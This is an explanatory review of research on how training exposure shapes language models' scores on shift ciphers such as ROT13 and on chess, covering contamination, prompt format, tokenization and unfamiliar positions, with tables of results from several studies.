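GPT-4 got the letters in its steps right slightly less often for rot-13 than for rot-4, so if it had simply joined them together, it would have scored lower on rot-13. It did better on rot-13 only in the final answer, which was often right even when the steps contained an error. For likely words, some of these corrections must be guesses from context or spelling, which is why they also happened with rot-4. Guessing familiar words doesn't help with nonsense words, and on those GPT-4 corrected its errors only once with rot-4 but 19 times with rot-13.

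Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could solve rot-13 either by using the steps it had written or by going straight from the encoded word to the decoded one from memory. In rot-4 it had only the steps. The table also shows GPT-4's preference for likely text. For unlikely words in rot-4, it wrote all the right letters 21 times but then gave a wrong answer in 14 of those cases.

Since the direct route worked for nonsense, GPT-4 cannot have relied only on whole words that it had seen encoded. It must have stored something smaller for ROT13, such as single letters or short groups. Musawi and Lu's results for GPT-4o with a shift of 3 look different. When GPT-4o could answer freely, it got the first letter of nonsense strings right 94% of the time with a shift of 3 and between 92% and 98% with the three rarer shifts. By the third letter, its accuracy had fallen to 76% with a shift of 3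 and to between 64% and 76% with the others. Familiarity with the shift therefore gave it little or no advantage on individual letters. With real words and a shift of 3, however, it got each of the first three letters right at least 98% of the time, which is further evidence that it had stored encoded words for that shift.

Nobody has established why the two cases differ. They involve different models and shifts, and neither GPT-4's nor GPT-4o's training data is public. ROT13 may also be easier for a model to store letter by letter, because it swaps letters in 13 pairs (A with N, B with O and so on), while any other shift needs 26 separate correspondences.

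A model that practices only a few ciphers may not need to learn a general method. Shen and Smith (2025) tested this in *ALICE* by training small models to solve cryptograms, puzzles in which each letter stands for another according to an arbitrary table. There are 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) such tables, and the models had to work out the right one from the encoded text. Shen and Smith kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied the number of different tables from 10 to 10,000.

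Models that trained on 1,000 tables or fewer did well on their training examples but, unlike the model that trained on 1,500, could not reliably solve puzzles with new tables. Their training error also fell much faster, which Shen and Smith take as a sign that these models had memorized the tables. All the models had the same amount of training, so the variety of that training determined whether they learned a method that worked on new ciphers.

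This experiment shows that concentrated practice can lead a model to store answers instead of learning the rule that varied practice would teach it. It doesn't show how many shifts a large language model would need to see to learn the rule. The models had 85 million parameters and trained only on cryptograms, and solving a cryptogram without the key is a different task from applying a known shift. A model could also store all 25 possible shifts without learning any rule. But the result fits GPT-4's scores, because web text contains many examples of three shifts and few of the other 22.

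### The splitting of text into tokens

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can spell their tokens, which usually contain several letters, so poor spelling does not explain their failures at ciphers. McCoy and colleagues asked them to spell 1,000 words that were single tokens, and they got 99.8% and 99.9% right. Tokens also cannot explain the effect of likely answers in Prabhakar and colleagues' experiment, since every correct word there consisted of two tokens, with the same two lengths each time.

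These checks don't rule out an effect of tokenization. The same sentence becomes a different string of letters under each shift, and a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, will cut each string differently. If it happened to cut ROT13 text into pieces that are easier for a model to use, ROT13 would have an advantage unrelated to practice on the task. The spelling test used ordinary words, so it is weak evidence of how well a model can read the pieces of an encoded word. But to explain the scores, tokenization would have to happen to favor the same three shifts that are most common on the web.

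Some evidence suggests that the way text is split into tokens affects how well models decode ciphers. *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?*, a March 2025 blog post, reports a test that added a fixed number to the code of every character in a message and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for only the decoded text. Success fell as the number grew, but it was nearly perfect at 118,784, which turns ordinary letters into Byzantine musical symbols. In one of OpenAI's public tokenizers, almost every one of these symbols becomes three tokens. The first two are always the same, and the third token's number increases by one with each successive letter, so each letter has its own token, unlike in ordinary text.

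In the post, this is only a hint, because a model has no direct access to the numbers of its tokens and Anthropic's tokenizer is not public. The test also used only six messages for each number. Still, the test shows that a model can handle a strange-looking cipher better than more familiar ones, for reasons that counting web pages about ciphers would not reveal.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had trouble writing down an answer even after it had worked out the letters. In February 2025, Musawi and Lu asked it five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. The correct answer is "udnler coptzh". R1 could produce correct intermediate steps, but all five final answers were wrong, and in four of them the only mistake was a swap of two neighboring letters. A shifting error would have produced a wrong letter, as it did in the fifth answer. The swaps suggest that R1 had difficulty assembling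 an unfamiliar string, and tokenization may well be part of the reason. This happened with one of the most common shifts, so it can't explain why models do better on common shifts than on rare ones.

### Learning a cipher from examples in the prompt

In Musawi and Lu's test, fifty solved examples in the prompt made almost no difference to GPT-4o's scores on rare shifts, although a model could in principle make up for a lack of practice by learning a new cipher from such examples. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of substitution to measure how much models learn from examples in the prompt.

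Fang and colleagues gave models tasks such as deciding whether a product review was positive or negative, along with solved examples. They replaced many of the words in the reviews according to a fixed table, so that every "love" might become "today". A model could work out these replacements from the examples. In a control version, they replaced each occurrence of the same words with a new random word, so there was no pattern to work out. A model could still do fairly well on both versions by using the unchanged words, so Fang and colleagues measured learning as the difference between the two scores.

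With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly when the replacements were consistent and 64.7% when they were random. With 50 examples, the scores were 82.6% and 72.5%. Across four models and four tasks with 20 examples, consistent replacement gave the higher score in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 9.5 points. A much larger version of Llama 3.1 scored higher overall, but consistent replacement raised its score by about the same amount.

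Models can pick up part of a new mapping from a prompt, but they don't learn it nearly as well as one they have seen many times in training. Partial knowledge of a mapping is also less useful for decoding than for classification. A model can recognize a positive review after working out a few words, but it needs every letter to decode a sentence.

### Reasoning models and what remains of the gap

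McCoy and colleagues found that the September 2024 preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 still performed better when the correct answer was likely text. Its accuracy on shift ciphers was 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely.

On less likely sentences, which are harder, o1 did better with rot-13 than with the much rarer rot-12. Practice therefore still had an effect, though a smaller one than before. On likely sentences, o1 did about equally well with both ciphers, perhaps because the test had become too easy to show a difference.

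The length of o1's reasoning was a second measure of difficulty. OpenAI did not show users the reasoning, but it did report its length in tokens. On the set where accuracy was nearly identical, o1 used far more tokens for rot-12 than for rot-13. It also used far more to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it got 99.9% and 100% of these right, respectively. The model can therefore score equally on two tasks but need much more reasoning for one of them. Users would pay more and wait longer for that task, and the model would probably make more errors on it if its reasoning were more tightly limited.

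QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that Musawi and Lu tested on nonsense strings, decoded none of them correctly. It often wrote that its result must be wrong because it was not English, and it reached its token limit before giving an answer. Its preference for likely text thus appeared as an argument in its reasoning.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports the broadest later test of all 25 shifts. It used the most likely of Prabhakar and colleagues' seven-letter words, 25 for each shift. One prompt instructed models to reason step by step. In another, the model first wrote strategies for three example words without the answers, then turned them into a general instruction and followed it on new words.

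| Model | Step-by-step prompt | With its own instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 80% | 87% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 94% | 97% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98% | 98% |

These averages limit how large the remaining gap between common and rare shifts can be. At high effort, o3-mini got 615 of 625 words right. Even if all 10 errors fell on the 22 rare shifts, it decoded more than 98% of the words in those shifts, so the gap was less than 2 points. GPT-4o got 497 right with the step-by-step prompt. Its gap was at most about 23 points, with no errors on the three common shifts and about 77% on the rare ones. Musawi and Lu's results for GPT-4o are similar. When it wrote out its steps, it decoded 100% of real phrases with a shift of 3, 80% with a shift of 6 and 68% with a shift of 9.

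Chen and colleagues found that the instructions helped most on uncommon shifts, perhaps because they reminded models to return to A after Z. On rot-10, GPT-4o often confused the positions of s and t, the 19th and 20th letters. Other errors had nothing to do with ciphers. A prompt that asked o3-mini to first choose a strategy cut its score at high effort from 98% to 25%, largely because the model gave its answers in the wrong format. A low cipher score may therefore reflect the format of the answers, which is worth checking before drawing conclusions about reasoning.

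The size of the gap depends on what the model is allowed to do before it answers. When GPT-4o had to give only the answer, it scored more than 50 points higher on real phrases with a shift of 3 than with rarer shifts. With extended reasoning, o3-mini had almost no gap on likely words. Code execution should remove the gap entirely. GPT-4o could already write correct functions for shift ciphers, so a system that also ran them would score the same on rot-2 and rot-13, though this would demonstrate the ability to write and use a short program.

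All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have closed more of the gap. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) describes an informal test from April 2026 in which he gave several models a message in ROT13. The models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google decoded it, but a safety filter paused the conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before it did. The test cannot show whether the gap has narrowed, because it used one message and only a shift of 13, where high scores reveal the least about performance on other shifts. A much better test would use the less likely sentences on which o1 still had a gap.

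### Whether the ROT13 gap is contamination

Musawi and Lu call the advantage of common shifts contamination. They want ciphers to test logical deduction, arithmetic and generalization, and someone who can shift letters by three places should be able to shift them by six. If a model can shift by three but not by six, its score with a shift of 3 overstates all three abilities. On this view, it hardly matters whether the training data contained the test phrases. The model did well because of what it had seen in training, so its score would mislead a reader who took it as evidence of reasoning, just as a score on a leaked question would.

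They say that contamination should give no advantage on a contamination-resistant benchmark. If the advantage with a shift of 3 comes from contamination, the part of their own benchmark that uses this shift fails that requirement, however many new phrases they write. To meet it, they would have to use only rare shifts or invent a new alphabet, and a rare shift would stay rare only until developers began to train on it.

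The opposing view is that the ROT13 score correctly measures a narrow skill that the model learned from practice. The best evidence for this is Prabhakar and colleagues' nonsense words. GPT-4 decoded 26 of 100 such words in ROT13 and 8 in rot-4. It is very unlikely to have seen many of them in encoded form, so what it had learned about ROT13 carried over to new messages, as a skill should. Similarly, a regular on a puzzle forum might read ROT13 almost at sight but need pencil and paper for rot-2, and nobody would say that this person had cheated on a test of ROT13.

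The second view is right about what to call the gap. The model keeps its advantage on ROT13 with new sentences and even nonsense words, so the advantage comes from task exposure, and the usual remedies for leaked questions would not help. Writing new sentences would not change the gap. Removing ROT13 messages from the training data might close it, but the model would lose a skill that some users want and would be no better at rot-2.

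Musawi and Lu are nonetheless right that the score is a misleading measure of reasoning. GPT-4's 51% doesn't even apply to all ROT13 text, since its accuracy fell to 13% when the words were in an unlikely order. Someone using it to decode a password or an unusual surname would have had good reason to expect a lower success rate, even though ROT13 was the cipher it had been trained on most.

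## Full chess games and the game records in OpenAI's training data

Training on a task can also put one model far ahead of another at it. In September 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from the generation before GPT-4, played chess at an estimated 1750 to 1800 Elo, about the level of a good club player. GPT-4, though more capable in general, played far worse and often made illegal moves. OpenAI had trained at least some of its models on large numbers of game records. These records probably account for most of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's strength, but how well a model could use such training depended heavily on the form of the prompt.

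### Prompts that look like game records

Elo is a rating of playing strength computed from game results. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Someone rated 400 points below an opponent should therefore score about 9%.

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on September 18, 2023. The same day, Grant Slatton (2023) reported in a Twitter thread that it played chess at around 1800 Elo. The model is a completion model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. GPT-4 and the other models behind ChatGPT are chat models, which OpenAI trains further to reply to messages. That training includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people rate highly.

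Slatton had earlier tried to build a chess bot from GPT-4, hoping for about 1000 Elo. He described the board in the prompt and had the model reason step by step, but it lost badly to a chess engine that looked only one move ahead. With the new model, he took another user's advice to leave out the board description and the reasoning and supply little more than a list of moves in PGN.

PGN, or Portable Game Notation, is the usual way to record a chess game as text. A few lines in square brackets give the players, their ratings and the result, and the numbered moves follow. This invented example is typical of the prompts:

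```
[Event "Spring Open"]
[White "Larsson, Eva"]
[Black "Okafor, Daniel"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "2610"]
[BlackElo "2585"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.
```

Here e4 means that a pawn moves to the square e4, and Nf3 that a knight moves to f3. The text stops just before White's third move. A model trained on many game records will probably continue with a common move such as Bb5, which moves a bishop to b5. A program then adds that move and the opponent's reply to the record and sends the longer text back to the model.

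With prompts of this kind, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct easily beat the open-source chess engine Stockfish at level 4 on the website Lichess, which Slatton put at 1700 Elo. It lost respectably to level 5, which he put at 2000.

Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected the model to Lichess so that anyone could play against it, and found that it could beat him. He stressed that it produces the most likely continuation of the game record, which is usually but not always a good move. He gave it a game that began 1. e4 e5 2. Ke2, a joke opening called the Bongcloud in which White moves the king on the second move. The model answered Ke7, moving its own king too. That is one of the worst replies available, but people seldom play the Bongcloud seriously, and their opponents often play along by moving their kings too.

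### Acher's 878 games

Mathieu Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, ran a much larger test on a budget of $100. Four OpenAI models played 878 games, some against a program that picked legal moves at random and the rest against Stockfish, weakened to between 1300 and 2000 Elo. The two completion models received a PGN record. The two chat models tended to write explanations when given one, so Acher instructed them to play as a grandmaster and sent the moves as a series of messages. These are the results against Stockfish.

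| Model | Prompt | Games | Games with an illegal output | Elo, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Game record | 439 | 70 (16%) | 1696 |
| text-davinci-003 | Game record | 52 | 51 (98%) | Too few legal games |
| GPT-4 | Chat messages | 94 | 30 (32%) | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat messages | 30 | 28 (93%) | Too few legal games |

The rating of 1696 counts every illegal output as a loss. On that basis, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 142 points in 439 games, or 32%. By the formula above, a player who scores 32% is about 130 rating points weaker than the opposition, and the model's opponents averaged roughly 1830. Leaving out the 70 games with an illegal output raises the score to 38% and the rating to 1743.

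Temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, made a larger difference. At zero, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token, Acher estimated a rating of 1742 for all games and 1789 for legal ones. At 0.8, the ratings were 1519 and 1573. His final estimate was 1750, plus or minus 50. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since the strength of a weakened Stockfish is itself an estimate.

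Some users suspected that the model played well because the header contained a famous name. Acher's usual header described a world championship match with Magnus Carlsen as White. When he replaced it with an ordinary tournament and different players, the model's rating was 1752, practically the same as before. However, both headers listed player ratings above 2600, so the comparison cannot show how the model would have played with a header listing two beginners.

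### Illegal moves per game and per move

Reports of how often gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played illegal moves seem to conflict. Slatton saw none, and Carlini saw none in a few thousand moves. A user quoted in Slatton's thread found that 99.7% of 8,000 moves were legal, but Acher found that 16% of games contained an illegal move.

The last two figures agree, because they divide the same kind of count by different totals. Acher's 70 illegal outputs came from 439 games, which is 16%, and from 23,066 moves, which is 0.3%. If each move is illegal with probability q and the model makes n moves in a game, the chance of at least one illegal move is

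1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 0.3% of moves are illegal and a game has 53 moves, Acher's average, the chance of at least one illegal move in a game is about 15%. The other user's 8,000 moves came from 180 games and included about 24 illegal ones, which could have affected up to 13% of the games. The per-game rate is more useful when the first illegal move forfeits the game, while the per-move rate is better for comparing tests with games of different lengths.

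Most of Acher's 70 illegal outputs were also not really chess mistakes, because in 53 of them the model wrote all or part of "1-0", the notation for a White win in game records. Nearly all of these came when it was playing Black. Acher analyzed 48 of the positions with Stockfish, which found a forced checkmate in 19 and a clear advantage for White in 25 more. Human players resign in such positions, so many real records stop there. The header may have contributed too, since Acher's prompts listed White as the winner from the start. Carlini's header listed the result as a draw, and he reports no outputs of this kind.

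Another six outputs were pawn promotions that did not name the new piece, and five were the start of a written comment. The remaining six were illegal moves, such as moving a piece that shields its own king from attack. They occurred in 1.4% of games and made up 0.03% of moves. At that rate, a run of 3,000 moves would contain no illegal moves almost half the time, so it is not surprising that Carlini found none.

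GPT-4 broke the rules of chess more than twenty times as often per move as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Its rate of illegal outputs was only about twice as high (0.66% against 0.3% per move), but nearly all of its 30 illegal outputs against Stockfish were forbidden moves, while few of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's were. Acher had also made the task easier for GPT-4 by completing its promotions automatically, which he did not do for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

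### The chess evaluation in OpenAI's public repository

A user in Slatton's thread guessed that the older model was so much better because of a chess evaluation that someone had added six months earlier to OpenAI's *Evals*, a public repository of tests that accepted outside contributions. If OpenAI had trained on the contributed questions, the model's chess would look like a case of leaked test items. The repository's terms would have allowed this, since OpenAI reserved the right to use contributed data to improve its products.

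The repository listing in Weights & Biases' *Registry Info* has two chess entries, "chess" and "chess-piece-count", and a test on decoding Caesar ciphers. Both chess entries are settings files of about 300 bytes or less. As a guide by Tessl explains, such a file points to a separate data file in which each row holds a prompt and an ideal answer. Each row therefore tests a single reply, such as a move in a given position or a number of pieces.

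Leaked rows of this kind could not have produced the strength that Acher measured, because they would help only in the positions they covered. Chess games soon leave familiar positions, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct averaged about 53 moves a game against Stockfish. Even if the leaked rows had supplied its first ten moves in every game, the model would still have had to find more than 40 others, and one bad blunder among them usually loses the game. Carlini also found that the model played remarkably well in positions that had never occurred online.

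In a second version of the conjecture, the evaluation drew OpenAI's attention to chess, and the company then trained the model on many more games. Commenters on Hacker News argued in 2024 that OpenAI had treated chess as a benchmark worth winning and lost interest when the publicity faded. This would be task exposure, not leakage, and it could explain strong play over whole games. But there is no direct evidence for it, and OpenAI had chess games before the evaluation existed. The pretraining data for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, already contained chess.

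The errors make it unlikely that OpenAI was secretly passing the moves to a chess engine, as other commenters suspected. An engine returns a complete legal move every time, so it would not leave a promotion unfinished or start a comment. It also would not be expected to answer the Bongcloud with another Bongcloud.

### Games by players rated 1800 or higher

OpenAI confirmed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023) that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and that "only games with players of Elo 1800 or higher were included". The paper studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and used chess puzzles as one of its tasks. Willison (2024) quotes the passage, which is from the paper's appendix, in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*.

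The filter matters because a language model learns to continue the games it has seen, including their mistakes. An unfiltered collection scraped from the web would contain many games by beginners, and a model that imitated them would play badly. OpenAI kept only games by stronger players, so the most likely next move is a fairly good one.

The match between the 1800 threshold and the estimated strength of 1750 to 1800 may well be a coincidence. The threshold is a minimum, so the average player in the data was stronger than that. Ratings from different sources also can't be compared directly. Acher notes that Lichess ratings tend to run higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation, and the scale OpenAI used is not given in the quoted passage.

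A larger gap in the evidence is that the passage concerns GPT-4, and OpenAI has not said what chess data it used to train gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The company may well have used the same collection for both, and a remark by Boris Power, a member of its technical staff, is some evidence that it did. Before gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came out, Power had put the playing strength at around 1800, and Slatton took him to be talking about GPT-4. Slatton had doubted the figure after his own attempts with GPT-4, but the games gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played convinced him.

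If both models trained on such games, the data alone cannot explain why one of them played so much better.

### Whether chat training damaged the ability

Acher regarded his results as the first solid evidence that training a model for chat makes it worse at a well-defined problem. The two chat models did worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but they also received a different kind of prompt and may have had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of chat training.

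The results of two models are evidence against a simple explanation based on chat training. The older text-davinci-003 is a completion model and received the same game record as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, yet it made an illegal move in all but one of its games, after an average of 12 moves, so a suitable prompt is not enough. Carlini points out that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was itself trained to follow instructions, so such training does not always ruin a model's chess.

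In November 2024, the blogger dynomight tested 13 models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. The difference between raw and chat versions was much smaller for other companies' models than for OpenAI's. This suggests that the other companies' models played badly mainly because they had little chess ability even before chat training.

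Some details of the test give reason to doubt its results. Readers on Hacker News noticed that dynomight gave OpenAI's models ten attempts at a legal move and picked a legal move at random if they all failed, so some of the moves were not the model's own. Open models also played much worse if the prompt ended with a space. One forum reader objected that the raw models had received instructions instead of a text to continue, which is what they would normally get.

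According to Willison, a follow-up by dynomight a week later found that two changes to the prompt brought GPT-4o, a chat model, almost to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One was to include three examples of a game record with a valid next move. The other was to have the model repeat the whole game record before adding its own move. Three examples are too few to teach chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the ability, which the usual chat format had hidden. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had made a similar point before the instruct model appeared, putting ChatGPT at around 1000 Elo with the right prompt.

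Together, the experiments suggest that strong play required both many game records in training and a prompt that resembled them. The older text-davinci-003 received such a prompt but apparently hadn't been trained on enough chess data. GPT-4 had the data, but in Acher's test it received only a chat version of the prompt. This explanation fits every result above, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it by training the same model with and without the games.

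### Playing through a conversation

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) removes the game record by starting a new conversation for every move, with no memory of earlier ones. The model can request the board drawn in text symbols, request a list of legal moves, or make a move in a format such as "e7e5", which names the starting and destination squares. It loses the game if it fails three times in a row to give a valid action, or if it uses ten turns without moving.

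The first opponent picked its moves at random. Each model played 30 games with Black, and a game that lasted 100 moves was a draw. Models trained for extended reasoning won 45% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. The models without this training lost 72% of their games by breaking the rules of the conversation, compared with 24% for the reasoning models. On an early version of the project's web page, Saplin reported no wins for any language model. When two random players met, White won 10.5% of the time.

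GPT-4o won one of its 30 games against an opponent that moved at random, lost two and drew 27. In Acher's test, the older GPT-4 had scored 58.5 points against a random opponent in the 59 games where it made only legal moves. It had made an illegal move in another 26 games. The two tests used different models and rules, so the comparison is loose. dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by making the prompt more like a game record, but here it could not reliably checkmate a random opponent.

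Kolasani and colleagues then matched the best reasoning models against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength, and gave each model the Elo rating that best fit its results. OpenAI's o3, set to low reasoning effort, rated highest at 758, slightly above the average player on chess.com, whose ratings they used as their scale. Acher's 1750 is not directly comparable because it rests on estimates for a different engine, but the different scales probably can't explain the whole gap of about 1,000 points. Although o3 is a 2025 reasoning model and far stronger at mathematics and programming than the older model Acher tested, it played much weaker chess through a conversation than the older model had played by continuing game records.

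Changes to the conversation had large effects on some models. The table gives scores against the random opponent, counting a draw as half a win, for two reasoning models at low effort. FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) describes a position in one line of text.

| Version of the test | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, no other actions | 71.7% | 96.7% |
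| Board in FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| No list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Previous moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |

With 30 games per version, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 8 points. Grok's gain from seeing the previous moves could therefore be due to chance, while o4-mini's gains from the simpler conversation and from FEN probably are not. Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok's score by 25 points but did not lower o4-mini's. Testing only one version would not have shown how differently the two models depend on the format.

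None of these versions asked a model to continue a PGN record. Kolasani and colleagues criticize earlier claims about chess for relying on such completions and on idealized prompts. They think a general reasoner should be able to handle a plain conversation about a game whose rules it knows. That is a fair demand on reasoning, but a low score may reflect trouble with the conversation rather than weak chess, as the results for o4-mini show. They also argue that new games prevent a model from memorizing the test. New games rule out leaked answers, but a model can still benefit from training on similar games, just as it can with new phrases in a common cipher.

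Later results are mixed. In an August 2025 tournament between language models, o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. The Spectator found the games a huge step forward from those of two years before. Almost all of them began with the Sicilian defense, a popular opening, and the serious errors came later, as one would expect if the models had trained most on openings. *ChessBench* (2026), a July summary of another set of tests, written by Anthropic's Claude, still put leading models at novice level. Even with a list of the legal moves, Claude Opus chose a legal one only 73% of the time, up from 8% without the list.

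### When practice makes a comparison unfair

A ranking of OpenAI's 2023 models by chess ability would have put gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct well above GPT-4. That ranking would have been correct for choosing a chess opponent, regardless of how the model had become good at chess, but wrong as a ranking of reasoning ability. When models have had unequal practice at a task, comparing their scores is unfair if the conclusion is about more than that task.

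Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, who described how developers train on the test task without leaking any questions, proposed correcting for this by giving every model the same additional training on the same task-relevant data before testing. A model that has already trained heavily on such data should gain little from this, while one that has not trained on any may gain a lot.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
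|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| After equal practice, case 1 | 73% | 72% | 1 point |
| After equal practice, case 2 | 80% | 66% | 14 points |

In the first case, nearly all of A's lead came from practice. In the second, A keeps its lead after both have practiced, so it probably has some other advantage.

They applied the method to open models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Models released after about November 2023 did better than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation, but this advantage largely disappeared once both groups had received the same task training. Much of the apparent progress on these two benchmarks therefore came from better preparation for this kind of question, rather than from improvements in how developers build models.

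The adjustment also changed the evidence on emergence, the idea that some abilities appear suddenly once a model reaches a certain size. On MMLU, small models score no better than random guessing, and only larger ones do better. With task training, smaller models also scored above chance, and scores rose more gradually with size. This suggests that the smaller models had seemed to lack the ability partly because they hadn't practiced for the test.

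For chess, the equivalent would be to train each model on the same games and have them play the same opponents from the same kind of prompt. If GPT-4 then overtook gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the original gap would have come from differences in chess training and prompt format. Adding three examples to the prompt did something similar for GPT-4o, but it mainly corrected for the format. It could not make up for a shortage of chess in a Llama model's training, for instance.

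The correction works only if the added training is enough to offset differences in the models' earlier training. Training on a few thousand games would not bring a model without chess data up to the level of one that had trained on millions. The evaluator must also be able to train every model in the comparison, which usually excludes the leading commercial models or leaves their developers in control of the training. The adjusted score estimates how well a model could play after more training, but a user who wants to play chess with it needs to know how well it plays now.

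## Chess positions that models are unlikely to have seen

Most chess games soon reach a position that nobody has recorded before, so chess seems a good test for models that may have memorized other benchmarks. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) put the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷ in *ChessArena* and write that this "virtually eliminates data contamination concerns". After the opening, a test position is unlikely to be in a model's training data, but the model can still play it well because it was trained on similar ones. When researchers tested models on both familiar and unfamiliar positions, the models played much worse and made illegal moves more often in the unfamiliar ones. Part of the drop came from the unfamiliar positions being harder and from limits on how long the models could reason.

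### Why new games still contain familiar positions

The large number of possible chess positions does not rule out repetition, because games reach some positions more often than others. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on 530 million positions from 10 million games played on Lichess in one month. They took their test positions from 1,000 games played the following month. The training set contained 14.7% of the test positions, mostly from the first few moves, because players keep choosing the same popular openings. If 10⁴⁷ positions were all equally likely, the chance of finding a given test position in the training set would be about 5 × 10⁻³⁹.

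In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) measured how quickly games reach positions that are missing from records of earlier games. They simulated 50 games by choosing among a chess engine's three best moves, and looked up every position in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. At first the database contained most of the positions, but the share fell rapidly and was lowest around move 30. Some well-studied openings are exceptions because players know them more than thirty moves deep. A model that plays a whole game may therefore have memorized the early positions, but it soon reaches positions it is unlikely to have seen.

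Training on chess also helps a model in positions it has not seen. Ruoss and colleagues' largest model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, without calculating ahead. They argue that memorization cannot explain this because nearly every game contained many new positions. The model could not have stored those positions, but it had learned from 15 billion move evaluations by the engine Stockfish, and what it learned carried over to new positions.

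ChessArena's results show the same effect. Language models there play whole games against each other and against simple programs. In more than 800 games, no language model beat Maia-1100, a program of amateur strength, and some rated below a player that picked legal moves at random. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was one of the weakest, with a rating of 1335. Liu and colleagues then trained it on chess discussions and games from the platform, followed by reinforcement learning with Stockfish as the judge. Its rating rose to 1776, higher than that of GPT-4.1, a leading general model of the time. By the Elo formula, a player rated 441 points higher than an opponent should score about 93% against them. The trained model still had to play new games, so nearly all of the gain must have come from task exposure.

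ChessArena also includes a separate test of 1,008 puzzles from a public Lichess collection. Lichess publishes the solutions along with the puzzles, so training data could contain exact copies of both, despite the huge number of possible chess positions.

### Common, random-move and random-placement positions

Pleiss and colleagues compared models on three groups of 500 positions that differ in how much they resemble recorded games. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers used the master database as a stand-in.

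| Group | How Pleiss and colleagues made the positions | Average number of legal moves | Side to move in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Found in at least 1,000 games in the database | 26.3 | 0.4% |
| Random-move | Ten random legal moves by each side from the usual start; not in the database | 31.2 | 3.4% |
| Random-placement | Both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares; not in the database | 19.8 | 54.0% |

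Positions reached by playing random moves still look somewhat like those in a normal game, with most pieces on the board and many pawns near their starting squares. Positions made by placing pieces at random are valid under the rules, but many are very unlikely to arise in a real game.

Each model received a position in FEN, the one-line description of a board, and had to name the best move with a justification of no more than three sentences. Pleiss and colleagues measured the quality of the move by its centipawn loss,

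loss = min(max(0, E₁ − E₂), 1000),

where E₁ and E₂ are Stockfish's evaluations of the position before and after the move, in hundredths of a pawn, from the point of view of the player who moves. If a player was ahead by 1.5 pawns and a move reduces this to 0.9, the loss is 150 − 90 = 60. A loss below 10 means that the move was about as good as the engine's choice, and one far above 100 is a serious blunder. Illegal moves counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum, because in this test they lost the game.

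The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 ran twice, once with minimal and once with moderate reasoning. Gemini ran at its lowest reasoning setting and Claude with extended thinking turned off. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o have no reasoning setting. These are the results for the two newest models.

| Model | Measure | Common | Random-move | Random-placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
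| Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |

The rules of chess are the same in all three groups, yet both models went from almost never breaking them to breaking them in more than half of the positions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning showed the same pattern. On random-placement positions, all three made illegal moves at least 70% of the time, and their legal moves were no better on average than random ones.

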